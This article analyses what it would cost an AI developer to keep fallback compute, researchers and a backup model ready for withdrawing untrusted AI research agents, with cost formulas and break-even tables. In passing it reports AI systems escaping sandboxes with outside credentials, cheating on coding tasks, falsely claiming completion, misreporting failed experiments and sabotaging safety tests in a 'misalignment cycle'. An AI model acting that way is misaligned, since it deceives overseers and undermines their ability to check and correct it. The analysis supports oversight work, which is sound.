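# The cost of keeping a fallback for AI alignment researchers, and the pressure to cut it

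## What is fallback capacity, and why would an AI developer need it?

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and how to tell whether they do. It covers training methods, tests for deception and sabotage, software that monitors a system as it works, and attempts to interpret a model's internal computations. For most of the field's short history, people did this research on AI systems. At the companies that build the most capable systems, AI agents (models that write and run code, launch experiments and delegate to other agents for hours at a time) now do much of the research behind new AI systems, including some of the work meant to make those systems safe.

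Fallback capacity is the computing capacity ("compute"), people and other AI systems that a developer keeps ready so that alignment research can continue if the developer stops trusting its main AI research agents.

### Handoff, deference and withdrawal

Handoff is the gradual transfer of AI research, including its review and decision-making, from people to AI agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, divides it into three components. Work execution includes writing research code, preparing training data and supplying the reward signal from which a model learns. Review means monitoring other agents for harmful behaviour and checking the quality of their plans and results. Decision-making ranges from choosing the next experiment to approving a costly training run or the release of a model.

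Deference is narrower than handing off work. A developer defers when it acts on an AI system's judgment about alignment or safety without independently checking it. If a researcher has an agent write a test for deception, and then tries the test on a model she has trained to deceive, she has handed off work without deferring. People can also end up deferring when the decision is formally theirs. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants chose, in 86% of cases, the option their AI agent had been covertly assigned to favour.

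Withdrawal means that the developer stops deferring to the system's research and judgments. This goes further than switching the agents off, because the developer also doubts the results the agents have already produced.

A developer might need to withdraw its AI agents because no company can yet guarantee that its agents are aligned, and the usual tests are becoming less informative. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, deliberately trained a misaligned model called "Hacker-Opus", and standard alignment evaluations did not distinguish it from production models, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Two models that Anthropic released in November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. The company concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help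 Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

A misaligned AI agent that helps with research could bias the training of its successor or sabotage the tests meant to detect misalignment. The successor could then do the same with greater skill. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". They present it as a threat model and do not claim that a full cycle has occurred. If one did, waiting for the next model would make matters worse, and the developer would need a way to do research that the suspect agents had not influenced.

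### How far handoff has gone

Anthropic has published the most detailed numbers on AI-written code. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. By November, Anthropic put the share above 90%. The company warns that lines of code measure quantity over quality.

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which covers more of research than writing code. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4, where AI "leads", an agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than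 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI does large chunks under close human direction. No measured area had reached AL5.

All of these figures are self-reported. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the industry has no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

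In one outside check, METR, an independent evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October 2026 and judged that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. According to Globaia's summary, METR credited AI with roughly 80% of that speedup, mostly from helping human researchers. This supports the claim that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic but does not verify the 26% figure.

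Review is now more automated than research. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, software screens every agent action before it takes effect, and a second system reads the transcripts afterwards. Raj reports that the second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that about 50 of those reach a person. Because the system flags one or two transcripts in every thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review 0.0001% or less.

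OpenAI disclosed similar results in March 2026. Over five months, the company monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories, which are records of an agent's steps through a task. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and went to its safety and security teams, and many of those came from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff, according to IT Brief UK. That is between 0.001% and 0.01% of the total.

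These small shares suggest that few people regularly inspect agents for misalignment, and a developer would depend on those people after a withdrawal. The shares do not prove neglect, because most agent activity is presumably routine and the figures count only dedicated safety review, leaving out the engineers who read agents' code as part of their jobs. Companies have handed off decision-making less than any other component. People still set the broad directions of research and approve the consequential go/no-go decisions. But companies face pressure to delegate more, since human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder.

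### A withdrawal, step by step

Suppose that on a Friday a monitor flags one of the agents running a developer's safety research. A reviewer reads the transcript and finds that the agent recorded a failed experiment as a success. By Sunday her team has found the same thing in a dozen other projects, always in tests that bear on whether the next model is safe to release. The agents involved all run on the same model, and the reviewers cannot tell whether the agents are careless, gaming a badly designed score, or misaligned.

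Stopping the AIs is the quickest step. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after that.

The backlog takes much longer, because the developer has to work out which earlier results it can still trust, including results that shaped models already in use. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flagged transcripts, which people would need 100 weeks to read at 50 a week. A company in an emergency would read faster, but review teams are small and cannot grow quickly.

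On Monday the developer has to decide who will do the research that week. It could keep the same agents and watch them more closely, but people can read so little of the agents' output that the developer would in practice still be trusting them. It could suspend alignment research and continue its other projects, but then its models would grow more capable while safety work was stopped. It could halt everything until it understands the fault, and risk falling behind competitors. Or it could hand the work to other researchers, human or AI, if it has kept a replacement ready.

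The work cannot wait, either, because finding out why the agents misreported their results requires alignment research. The developer has just stopped trusting the systems best equipped to do it.

### What could take over the research

Reserved compute is computing capacity that the fallback can claim immediately. It can stand idle or run interruptible work, meaning jobs the developer can stop at short notice. Alignment researchers need it because they learn mostly by training and testing models. Pistillo and colleagues cite an estimate, from an interview with the AI researcher Noam Brown, that a company with all the world's most brilliant people but a hundredth of the compute would probably make less progress than companies make today. Compute cannot supply judgment about which experiment to run or whether to believe the result.

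People can supply that judgment. In June 2026 Anthropic still considered humans better at deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. But they cannot match the agents' volume of work. Anthropic set a group of agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor on its own and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The comparison somewhat favors the agents because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

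OpenAI's data give another rough estimate of the gap. In November 2026, its research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, withdrawing every agent would leave about 15% (1/6.7) of the former effort. That percentage is an example of coverage, the share of normal alignment research that a fallback could sustain after withdrawal. The real number could be well above or below 15%, because the two kinds of workday are surely not worth the same and the ratio describes all of OpenAI's research, not just alignment.

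Human researchers may also be out of practice. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". If suspect agents were withdrawn, the team taking over would inherit a codebase that those agents had largely written.

A parallel AI system, either older or separately developed, could restore some of the volume. Developers already keep older models in service beside new ones. Help Net Security reports that when the safeguards on Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, Anthropic answers it with Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and with Opus 5 if it concerns biology. The aim is to prevent misuse, and answering one request is a much smaller job than running a research programme, but this is an existing example of an older model standing in for a newer one.

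An older system is not necessarily safer. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated computing environment). A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. On this measure, a developer that replaced Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5 would have chosen the worse-behaved system, although the 3.1% is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.2 often suspects that it is being tested. An older model from the same family may also have the flaw that prompted the withdrawal. Pistillo and colleagues raise the same worry about AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the agents they oversee. A separately developed system should reduce that risk, but its developers cannot guarantee its alignment either.

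A developer cannot simply pick the cheapest of the three ingredients. A human team without compute can reread old results but cannot run new experiments. A second AI system needs compute, and it also needs people to check it, or else the developer has only switched which AI system it defers to. If reviewers could read 50 transcripts a week from the old agents, they can read about 50 a week from the replacements. The scarcest ingredient limits coverage, so extra chips add little once the reviewers have no time to spare.

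### Where a fallback fits in the alignment tax

An alignment tax is any extra cost of building or running an AI system safely, compared with doing so without regard to safety. The reference entry *alignment tax* cites an April 2020 talk in which Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, distinguished two ways of dealing with it. One is to find ways to pay the tax, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it through research. In a similar entry, markovial and Dakara describe the extremes. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so alignment is functionally impossible.

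Jan Leike, writing while he led the safety team at OpenAI, divided the tax into three kinds:

- A performance tax is a loss of capability caused by alignment. Leike proposed measuring it by the extra compute a model needs, when in use, to win back the lost performance. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%.
- A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, was 5–20% of the cost of developing GPT-3, the model underneath it.
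- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a newly trained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3 this took about nine months. Leike thought that OpenAI could later do it in three, because it could reuse much of the code and data.

A standing fallback is closest to a development tax, since it too consists largely of researchers' time and compute. But much of what Leike counted is a one-off cost, because a company builds its training software once and reuses it for the next model. The developer must pay for a fallback every year, whether or not it ever withdraws its agents. If it stops paying, it soon loses the fallback, because the people take up other work and the chips go to other projects.

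Leike judged that most of the development tax did not depend on the size of the model. The cost of a fallback, however, rises as AI improves and does more research, because the fallback has to keep pace with the research it might replace. If agents double the amount of alignment research a company does, a fallback of fixed size covers half the share it did before.

A fallback can also add to the time-to-deployment tax, when the developer reserves chips that would otherwise have helped finish the next model sooner. The fallback does not reduce the product's performance, so customers would not notice if the developer quietly gave it up.

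Leike also argued that performance taxes matter less for an AI system that does alignment research, because it does not compete with other systems in a market. This favours a parallel AI system, since a developer could use a weaker model as its stand-in researcher. Delay would still matter. Leike wrote that developers would have to slow down or pause if alignment research fell behind the growth of AI capabilities, and he expected this to be very difficult to coordinate.

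## What would fallback capacity cost?

A developer pays for a fallback in three ways. It gives up some of the value of the chips it reserves, it employs researchers who could produce more elsewhere, and it maintains a second AI system. Together these make up the yearly standing cost:

standing cost = PK(1 − v) + N(w − b) + M

P is the price of using one accelerator (a specialised AI chip) for an hour, and K is the number of accelerator-hours the developer reserves each year. The developer recovers a share v of the chips' value by running interruptible work on them. N is the number of researchers in the fallback, w is the annual cost of each, and b is the value of the work each does in the meantime. M is the annual cost of maintaining the parallel AI system.

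With the illustrative inputs below, fallback capacity would cost $225 million a year, or 1.5% of a $15 billion research budget. Anthropic's accounts contain enough detail to check the budget and some evidence about the price of chips. The other inputs are much closer to guesses.

### Compute

The simplest reserve is a block of chips that nobody uses. A hundred million accelerator-hours a year is about 11,400 chips running around the clock. At $2.50 per chip-hour, they cost $250 million a year, and the developer recovers none of it because the chips stand idle (v = 0). The fallback team can start using them within minutes of a withdrawal, and no other team loses anything.

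Lending the chips to interruptible work is cheaper than leaving them idle. A training run can save its state every few minutes and resume later, and a long list of tests can be split into small jobs that can wait. If borrowed hours are worth 60% as much as ordinary ones (v = 0.6), the reserve costs $100 million a year instead of $250 million.

Time on chips borrowed from the fallback is worth less because the most valuable jobs usually can't be interrupted. Cloud companies sell interruptible capacity at a discount for the same reason. The fallback might need its chips back for months, which would be more disruptive than most interruptions. A sensible developer would therefore lend them only for work it could do without altogether, not for serving customers under contract or finishing a model that has a release date.

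Borrowers may gradually stop following that rule without anyone deciding to break it. A team might borrow 5,000 of the chips for tests it could easily drop. After a year without a recall, it might have planned its next project around the chips, hired people to run it and told the product group when to expect results. Recalling the chips would then mean cancelling a project that other people are waiting for.

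The formula leaves out the cost of recalling lent chips, because v measures only what lending is worth in ordinary times. The more useful the chips are to borrowers, the lower the standing cost of the reserve, but the more borrowers lose in a recall. At v = 0.6, borrowers get $150 million of value a year from the reserve, so a recall would cost them at least $12.5 million a month, not counting missed deadlines. That loss gives a manager a reason to hope the suspect agents are fine.

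Practice recalls would show which borrowers can really stop. Two one-week recalls a year would mean losing about $6 million of the $150 million, which is cheap for a test of whether the reserve is actually available.

P is hard to set because a developer with long contracts pays for its chips whether or not it uses them. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes around $450 billion under cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Leaving some of those chips idle would not increase the bill, so the cost of idling them is the value of what they would otherwise have produced.

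During a compute shortage, fallback capacity can cost far more than its contract price, because the chips could be serving customers instead. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic told investors customer demand exceeds its available compute. In the first half of 2026, the company took in $16.29 billion in revenue and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, or $6.84 of revenue for each dollar of serving cost. At that average, $250 million worth of chips would bring in about $1.7 billion if Anthropic used them for customers.

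That overstates the loss if the company can rent replacements, in which case P is the price of the replacement. Anthropic does rent them. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, and that this compute cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals. For a developer short of chips, the short-term price is therefore a better guide to the cost of a reserve than the price in its long contracts.

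A developer might also hold no reserve and rent chips only after a withdrawal. Anthropic's purchases show that a rich company can find billions of dollars' worth of chips outside its long contracts, but delivery takes time and the supplier may end the deal. The company agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for Nvidia chips, which Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* gives as an example of short-term compute. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic expected full capacity only in December 2026, and that after the first months of 2027 either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. A fallback that relied on such a contract could lose its chips during a withdrawal.

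### People

If the developer hires someone new as a fallback researcher, her cost, w, is her pay, including shares, plus the office and support she needs. If it moves her from another team, w is the value of the work she would have done there. In that case w excludes her pay, because the company would have paid her either way.

While she waits, she can repeat a sample of the agents' experiments by hand, read transcripts that the monitors flagged, or run small alignment projects of her own. The value of this work is b, and it could be high because few people at AI companies inspect what the agents do. If it were worth as much as her old job, the people in the fallback would cost nothing extra.

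Fallback researchers probably cost something, because they have to spend much of their time researching without AI help. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that researchers with less hands-on involvement could lose the detailed understanding of systems and code that they need to find errors. Fallback researchers keep that understanding by writing code, running experiments and interpreting results themselves, all of which AI agents would do faster.

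The cost of practising without AI rises as agents improve, even if a researcher's salary and practice time stay the same. Suppose a researcher produces work worth $1.5 million a year with AI help and half as much without it. If she spends two-thirds of her time working unaided, her output falls to $1 million, so the practice costs $500,000 a year. If better agents then double what she can produce with help to $3 million, while her unaided output stays the same, her total on the same schedule is $1.5 million and the annual cost triples to $1.5 million.

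The human part of a fallback gets more expensive as AI improves, even if the team stays the same size. A developer could respond by cutting practice hours. Its accounts would still show the same 150 researchers on the payroll, but the researchers would be less able to take over.

### A parallel AI system

A developer can keep an old model's weights in storage, keep an old model running, or train a separate one. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and storing them costs almost nothing. A model with two trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which costs around a hundred dollars a month to keep in ordinary cloud storage. Even several heavily guarded copies would cost very little compared with what the developer spends on chips and researchers.

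Turning stored weights into a working researcher would take a lot of work, though. Engineers would have to load the model onto current chips, repair any software that no longer supports it, connect it to the company's research tools, and test whether it can work in a codebase it has never seen. They would do this in an emergency, perhaps without the agents that normally write their code.

Anthropic's policy treats storing a model differently from running one. In its commitments on model deprecation, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. It did not promise to keep the models publicly available, explaining that the cost and complexity of doing so grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. If so, a developer that already runs one model saves little on the cost of running a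 second.

An internal fallback would cost less than a public service because it does not need enough chips for millions of users until a withdrawal happens. While customers still use the older model, they pay most of the cost of running it, and the developer pays only to test regularly how well it works as a researcher and to keep its tools current. Once the developer retires the model from public service, it has to pay the whole cost of keeping the model as a fallback.

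An older model also needs more compute to do the same work. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 cut the cost per task by about 40% from Opus 5, through lower prices and better efficiency, while preserving the company's margins. If Anthropic's own costs fell by as much, a fallback running Opus 5 would need about 1.7 times the compute to complete the same number of tasks. The resulting increase in K offsets part of the saving on M.

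Training a separate model would cost far more. A developer that spent 10% of a $15 billion research budget on one each year would pay $1.5 billion, more than six times the cost of the entire fallback in the worked case. The spending would have to continue because the separate model would otherwise soon be out of date. In return, the replacement is less likely to share the main system's flaw. The developer could get a separately developed model more cheaply by arranging access to a competitor's, if the competitor agreed and the developer could accept showing a rival its safety research.

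In the worked case, M is $50 million. At $2.50 an hour each, that would rent about 2,300 accelerators for a year, or fewer if it also paid for engineers to maintain them. This is enough to keep an older model tested and ready to run, while the large-scale work uses the reserved compute.

### The worked case and its inputs

In the main example, the developer reserves 100 million hours at $2.50 each and recovers 60% of their value, for a net cost of $100 million. It keeps 150 researchers who each cost $1.5 million and do work worth $1 million, which adds $75 million. The parallel AI system adds $50 million. The table shows the cost when one assumption changes at a time, and then when three of the unfavourable changes are combined.

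| Case | Compute ($m) | People ($m) | Parallel AI system ($m) | Total ($m) | Share of $15bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 100 | 75 | 50 | 225 | 1.5% |
| Chips stand idle (v = 0) | 250 | 75 | 50 | 375 | 2.5% |
| Chips cost $5 an hour | 200 | 75 | 50 | 325 | 2.2% |
| Researchers produce nothing meanwhile (b = 0) | 100 | 225 | 50 | 375 | 2.5% |
| Idle chips at $5 an hour, and b = 0 | 500 | 225 | 50 | 775 | 5.2% |
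| Separate model trained every year | 100 | 75 | 1,500 | 1,675 | 11.2% |

A price of $2.50 an hour is probably too low for a developer renting expensive short-term capacity. But doubling the price would raise the total by less than half, because it affects only one of the three terms. At $10 an hour, the total would be $525 million, or 3.5% of the budget.

The recovery rate of 60% is a guess about how much of a company's work can stop for months without notice. Anthropic runs its computing capacity as a single pool and assigns it wherever it is most productive, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*. This suggests that the chips themselves could move easily between uses. A reserve would be an exception to this practice, because the company would be holding part of the pool for a use that is unproductive in almost every year.

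Researchers' pay is hard to estimate from outside the company. Anthropic's operating expenses other than compute came to $15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives its headcount as about 5,300 at the end of September, which makes those expenses nearly $3 million per employee. Much of this was for things other than pay, including marketing, fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude and, in the third quarter, $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. These figures are consistent with a researcher costing $1.5 million a year but don't confirm it. The total depends on w and b only through their difference, so overestimating both by the same amount would not change it.

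The research budget is the best documented input. Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement a company needs before selling shares to the American public, in October 2026 and updated it on 2 November with *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of the year, and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. That is about $12 billion a year. The Financial Times, as relayed by Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, similarly puts the share of compute that serves paying customers at about a quarter.

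The $15 billion figure was out of date by the third quarter. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on compute in the nine months through September, which implies that it spent about $9.9 billion from July on. If two-thirds of that again went to research, the company was spending on research compute at a rate of $26 billion a year, and the $225 million fallback would be about 0.9% of that. Research's share may have been lower, since Anthropic could have bought much of its short-term capacity for customers. These figures also leave out salaries, which would make the budget larger and the fallback's share smaller.

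Anthropic could afford the fallback. It held $95.6 billion in cash and equivalents and $36.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of September, so spending $225 million on a year of the fallback would use less than 0.2% of its reserves. A small developer would find the same arrangement a serious burden, because $225 million is more than a fifth of a $1 billion research budget. It could shrink the reserve of chips in proportion, but it would still need enough researchers to cover the main areas of alignment research. Whether even a rich company should spend the money depends on how likely a withdrawal is and how much harm a fallback would prevent.

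### How a fixed reserve shrinks

A fallback can lose most of its share of a developer's research budget without anyone proposing a cut. If the budget doubles every year and spending on the fallback stays at $225 million, the fallback's share falls from 1.5% to 0.75% after one year, 0.38% after two and 0.19% after three. The company could still truthfully announce each year that it had protected all of its fallback spending.

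Doubling is slow by the industry's recent standards. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, finds that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI's spending grew about threefold a year. If research budgets grew as quickly, a fixed reserve would become a negligible share of them.

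| Yearly growth of the budget | Share now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.5% | 0.75% | 0.38% | 0.19% |
| 3x | 1.5% | 0.50% | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| 4x | 1.5% | 0.38% | 0.09% | 0.02% |

Growth at that speed may not last. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called computing capacity the company's biggest business dilemma and warned that buying too much could overstretch its finances, Dagens PS reports. But contracts Anthropic has already signed make at least one more doubling likely. Payments of $69.8 billion fall due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to CNN Chile. Compute cost the company about $22 billion over the previous twelve months, based on the nine-month figures and the 2025 total of $7.33 billion in Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*. The comparison is rough because the payments and the expenses may not fall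 in the same year.

A falling share matters only if alignment research grows along with the budget. If it does, the developer would have to raise spending on the fallback from $225 million to $1.8 billion to sustain the same fraction of that research after the budget doubles three times. It could instead set the reserve as a percentage of the budget from the start. Spending would then rise automatically, and managers would have to make a visible decision to stop the increase.

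Staff are harder to scale up than compute. Financial Express reports that Anthropic's headcount grew by about 170% in the year to September, while its compute expenses for the first nine months grew by 329%. A company that had enough chips could double its reserve of them by approving the change, but it would have to find and train the additional researchers while its other teams were trying to hire the same people.

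### How much research would it sustain?

The standing cost means little without an estimate of coverage. OpenAI's ratio of 5.7 agent workdays to each human workday gives coverage of 15% if an agent workday is worth as much as a human one. If an agent workday is worth q human workdays, coverage is 1/(1 + 5.7q), which is 8% at q = 2, 26% at q = 0.5, and 64% at q = 0.1. The ratio is therefore compatible with losing anywhere from about a third of research capacity to nearly all of it.

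Agent workdays probably overstate output. Agents can try the same problem many times at once, and each failed attempt adds to the total. They may also be idle much of the time. Pistillo and colleagues quote a report from Anthropic that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. It is uncertain whether the same is true at OpenAI and whether its count includes the waiting, but if both were so, the 5.7 days would contain only 1.14 days of activity, and coverage would rise to 47%.

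Adding workdays together is also a mistake because people and agents depend on each other. A researcher who spends an hour choosing the right experiment may make a week of agent work useful. She needs the agents to run the experiment, and without her they may run a bad one. Responding to METR's review of Anthropic, company co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI is speeding up its research but that it is hard to say by how much. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

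METR's findings allow a different estimate, based on the pace of progress instead of hours. If Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, which is 60% of the current pace. The same calculation gives 47% if the true multiple is 3 and 82% if it is 1.3.

Those numbers, though far better than 15%, are probably too hopeful for an actual withdrawal. Researchers already had some help from AI during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. They had also worked without today's agents for years, whereas a fallback team would have to relearn how to do so in a codebase that the agents had mostly written. And METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, which may be a poor guide to progress on alignment.

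Losing AI agents could disrupt alignment research more or less than other research. Chan and colleagues suggest that safety may be harder to speed up than capabilities because it is harder to measure. If agents contribute less to alignment research, people could sustain more of it alone. But withdrawing the agents would also create new alignment work, since researchers would have to find out what went wrong and recheck old results. Even a team that kept up 60% of its normal output might have little time left for its earlier research.

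Chan and colleagues recommend tracking several measures together, including researchers' time use, the number of researchers and how companies distribute compute, because no single measure captures automation well. The most direct evidence of what a fallback costs would be a trial that takes a few alignment teams off the main agents for a month and compares what they finish with what similar teams finish working as usual. The reduced output during that month would be part of the cost of keeping the fallback.

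Compute also limits the fallback. The 100 million reserved hours cost $250 million before lending, about 1.7% of the $15 billion budget. The reserve would replace a sixth of alignment research's compute if that research normally used 10% of the budget, and a twelfth if it used 20%, the share OpenAI pledged to alignment in 2023. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies report how they allocate compute. If they reported a separate figure for alignment, outsiders could use it in place of the 10% and 20% guesses.

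Matching the more hopeful estimate of what people could do is therefore expensive. At an alignment share of 10%, a reserve that replaced 60% of the normal compute would need $900 million worth of chips a year. If lending out the reserve recovered 60% of that cost, the reserve would cost $360 million, and the whole fallback would cost $485 million, or 3.2% of the budget. The developer might need less compute, because researchers working without agents would run fewer experiments. It might need more if it used an older model to restore the lost volume.

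## Is it worth the price?

Fallback capacity is a form of insurance: in a year when the developer has to withdraw its AI agents, it prevents part of a large loss. It is worth buying if

pqL > C

where C is the standing cost, p is the chance of a withdrawal in any one year, and L is the loss a withdrawal would cause without a fallback. The letter q now stands for the share of that loss that the fallback prevents.

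### The break-even chance of withdrawal

The fallback in the worked case has a standing cost of $225 million. If it prevents 30% of the loss from a withdrawal (q = 0.3), and a withdrawal without it would cost the developer $20 billion, it breaks even when the annual chance of a withdrawal is p = 225 / (0.3 × 20,000) = 3.75%, or about one every 27 years. If the same withdrawal would cost society $1 trillion, the break-even chance is 0.075% a year, or one in about 1,300 years.

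These inputs are illustrative. Anthropic took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so $20 billion is roughly three and a half months of its revenue, which it might lose if a model were delayed and some customers left. A trillion dollars is a little under 1% of what the world produces in a year. A serious accident with a misaligned system could cost much less or much more.

The guess for q is the weakest. A fallback that sustained 60% of normal alignment research would probably prevent less than 60% of the loss, because research cannot win back customers who have left or undo harm from a model already in use.

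| Case | Developer breaks even at (L = $20bn) | Society breaks even at (L = $1tn) |
|---|---|---|
| Main example: $225m, q = 0.3 | 3.75% | 0.075% |
| Fallback prevents only a tenth of the loss (q = 0.1) | 11.25% | 0.225% |
| Idle chips at $5 an hour and b = 0: $775m, q = 0.3 | 12.9% | 0.26% |
| $775m and q = 0.1 | 38.75% | 0.775% |

In the last row, the fallback is worth its price to the developer only if it expects a withdrawal more than once every three years, but it would be worth the price to society even with one every 130 years.

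The difference between the two columns is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who have no part in making it. If the $1 trillion includes the developer's own $20 billion, other people bear 98% of the loss. At a 1% chance of withdrawal, the fallback is worth $60 million a year to the developer and $3 billion a year to society. A developer that counted only its own losses would refuse to spend $225 million on it, although society would get back about 13 times that amount. At any chance between 0.075% and 3.75%, the developer would still refuse and society would still gain more than the fallback costs. Rivalry between developers can widen that range.

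Legal liability would close only part of the gap. Even if courts ordered Anthropic to pay for all the harm, its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments would cover about 13% of a $1 trillion loss.

The calculation also leaves out flaws that nobody finds. Suppose the agents have a 5% chance each year of developing a serious flaw, and the developer catches one such flaw in five, so p is 1%. When the developer misses a flaw, it keeps deferring to the flawed agents and never uses the fallback.

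### Why flawed research might go unnoticed

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could badly mislead a developer even if no agent is scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden objective. In its hypothetical case, a developer uses each generation of agents to assess the next. The developer wants an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming.

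Producing that estimate involves what they call "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". These have no clear criteria for success, and human judgment of the results is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much a laboratory test reveals about a model's behaviour in use. Another is combining many results whose errors may be related.

A simple calculation shows how much the second task matters. Suppose a developer starts with even odds that its next model is scheming, and ten papers each provide enough evidence to halve those odds. If the papers are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on the same mistaken or untested assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the probability at about 33%. The developer could then be far too confident that the model isn't scheming, even if every paper is correct on its own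 terms.

Human researchers make this mistake too. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with agents because copies of a model share weights, training data and training methods. They also expect agents' errors to be harder for reviewers to spot. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the remaining errors are ones those judges tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

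In most sciences, later experiments would expose such errors, but an alignment error may go unnoticed until the developer has released a misaligned model.

There is already some evidence for this. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such a task in 29% of samples. But people caught those cases, so they show that agents misreport their work, not that reviewers miss it. The claim about correlated, invisible errors is plausible but still needs measurement.

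If it is right, a human fallback is useful even before any agents are withdrawn. Researchers who repeat some of the agents' experiments by hand produce evidence that does not come from the same model weights. They will share some assumptions with the agents, which learned from the same literature, but a partly independent check could still make the developer more likely to find a flaw.

### Making withdrawal a real option

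A developer can promise to stop using agents it no longer trusts, but if stopping would end most of its alignment research, its staff and outsiders have good reason to doubt it would keep the promise.

A fallback makes the threat to withdraw more credible by lowering the cost of carrying it out. Suppose that continuing to defer to a misaligned system would eventually cost the developer $100 billion, while withdrawing costs $20 billion whether or not its suspicion is correct. The developer should then withdraw once it thinks the chance of misalignment is above 20%. A fallback that prevents 30% of the loss from withdrawing reduces that loss to $14 billion and the threshold to 14%. One that prevents 80% lowers the threshold to 4%.

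This matters because the evidence will probably be ambiguous, as in the example of the agents that recorded failed experiments as successes. A developer with no alternative would have to wait for stronger evidence and keep using the agents in the meantime.

### When could a developer trust automated research?

A fallback is worth less when a developer has better reasons to trust its agents. In his April 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith sets out three conditions for automating the work safely. The developer must be able to evaluate the research, including work that it cannot test empirically or check with formal methods. It must prevent scheming, or find a way to get good, safe work from agents that scheme. And it must provide enough time, data, compute and staff.

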